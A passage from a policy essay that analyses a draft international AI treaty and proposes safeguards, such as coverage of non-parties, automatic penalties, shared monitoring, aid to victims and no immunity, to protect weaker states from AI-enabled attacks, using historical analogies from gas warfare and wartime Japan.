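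AI development also moves faster than gas warfare did. Roosevelt's threat to Japan took about two years to become believable. According to figures in the draft treaty, 100,000 leading chips could reach its training limit of 10^24 operations in about three hours. A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, so only continuous monitoring could catch such a run in time. But a run that just passed the limit would not produce superintelligence, so the other parties would probably still have time to react.

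In one respect C might be better off than China was, because a small country today can rent or download capable AI models and use them to find weaknesses in its own networks. But the draft treaty denies non-parties the AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. A weak state that stayed outside, perhaps only because it did not trust the two powers in charge, would lose some of its means of defence.

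### What would protect weaker states?

The middle column below describes provisions that Scher and colleagues propose. The changes in the last column are inferences from the Japanese case.

| Safeguard | In the draft treaty | Change that would help C |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of non-parties | They lose access to AI infrastructure | Ban AI attacks on any country |
| Collective penalties | The Council may choose to act, by consensus | Start small penalties automatically |
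| Shared monitoring | The United States and China receive all information | Give victims the evidence too |
| Aid to victims | Joint protection of infrastructure comes in the fifth of six stages | Begin aid in the first stage |
| No immunity for data | Whistleblowers receive asylum | Refuse deals with those responsible |

The simplest change would be to cover non-parties. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China sign, which would leave most of the world's states outside the agreement at first. A rule that banned AI attacks on critical infrastructure anywhere would cover them all. Some governments might object that C would then be protected without accepting any limits. Reserving the other benefits, access to chips and technical help, for parties would answer that objection. Coverage alone would not stop A, just as the Geneva Protocol did not stop Italy, but it would give C a right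 to complain and remove one of A's excuses.

Automatic penalties would help most with B's reluctance to act. Under the draft, a guilty United States or China could veto its own punishment. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, which could make penalties harder to avoid. A treaty could suspend a small share of A's licences as soon as the technical body found that A had attacked C. B would not have to decide alone or take all the blame.

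Automatic penalties are dangerous if the finding is wrong. A fourth country might stage an attack on C to get A punished, and cyberattacks are hard to trace. Strong states might also refuse to sign. Finke warns that violations are more likely when an agreement leaves states too little sovereignty. Small, reversible penalties would reduce both problems but deter less. The licensing system is not ready either. Scher and colleagues say chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring.

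Monitoring under the draft would serve the two leading powers best. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China unfiltered, but other parties have no such guarantee. Any party may request a surprise inspection, but the Council must approve it unanimously, and the inspected country has a say in choosing the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not copy its voting rule, under which only a three-quarters majority can stop an inspection. That rule would help C more than a right to request inspections that A can veto.

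Monitoring would also be weaker where C most needs it. To make the treaty acceptable, Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks on sensitive computing centres, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies. A would be most likely to attack C from these centres. As a compromise, they could keep sealed records for inspectors to open after a serious complaint, though armed forces would probably resist even that.

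Insiders could partly fill the gap, as Imoto's diary and Kaneko's paper did for Ningbo. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers who report violations of the treaty or activities that seriously risk human extinction, and it protects their families. But an engineer who exposed an attack on C's hospitals would not clearly qualify unless the treaty also banned such attacks.

Countries can give aid without identifying the attacker or obtaining its consent. Software repairs, spare equipment and backup power could reduce what A gained by attacking C, much as gas masks reduced what Japan could gain by using gas against American troops. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence alone can keep up with AI-enabled attacks, because attackers may have capable systems before defenders have repaired every weakness. This is a good reason not to rely only on aid, but even a partial defence would help C. Recipients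 might use defensive tools to find weaknesses in other countries' networks, but it is more likely that rich countries would give too little, as Japan has to the fund for victims of chemical attacks.

The last safeguard concerns what happens after an attack. Suppose some of the engineers who attacked C fled to B with a copy of the AI system and records of how it had worked. B's intelligence agencies would want both, and might offer the engineers protection in return, as the United States did with Ishii's doctors. Scher and colleagues cite the American recruitment of German rocket engineers after the Second World War as a precedent for paying researchers to work in a state's interest. Their aim of keeping experts away from dangerous research is sensible. But the deal with Ishii came out of the same competition for enemy scientists, and it shows how easily payment for cooperation can turn into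 protection from trial.

A treaty could give asylum to people who report an attack but no immunity to those who ordered it or knowingly carried it out. It would also require B to hand any captured models and data to the joint technical body or destroy them under its supervision. These rules would be hard to enforce because B could make a secret deal with the engineers. The best protection would be to give C its own copy of the evidence, so that B could not promise the engineers that their actions would stay hidden.
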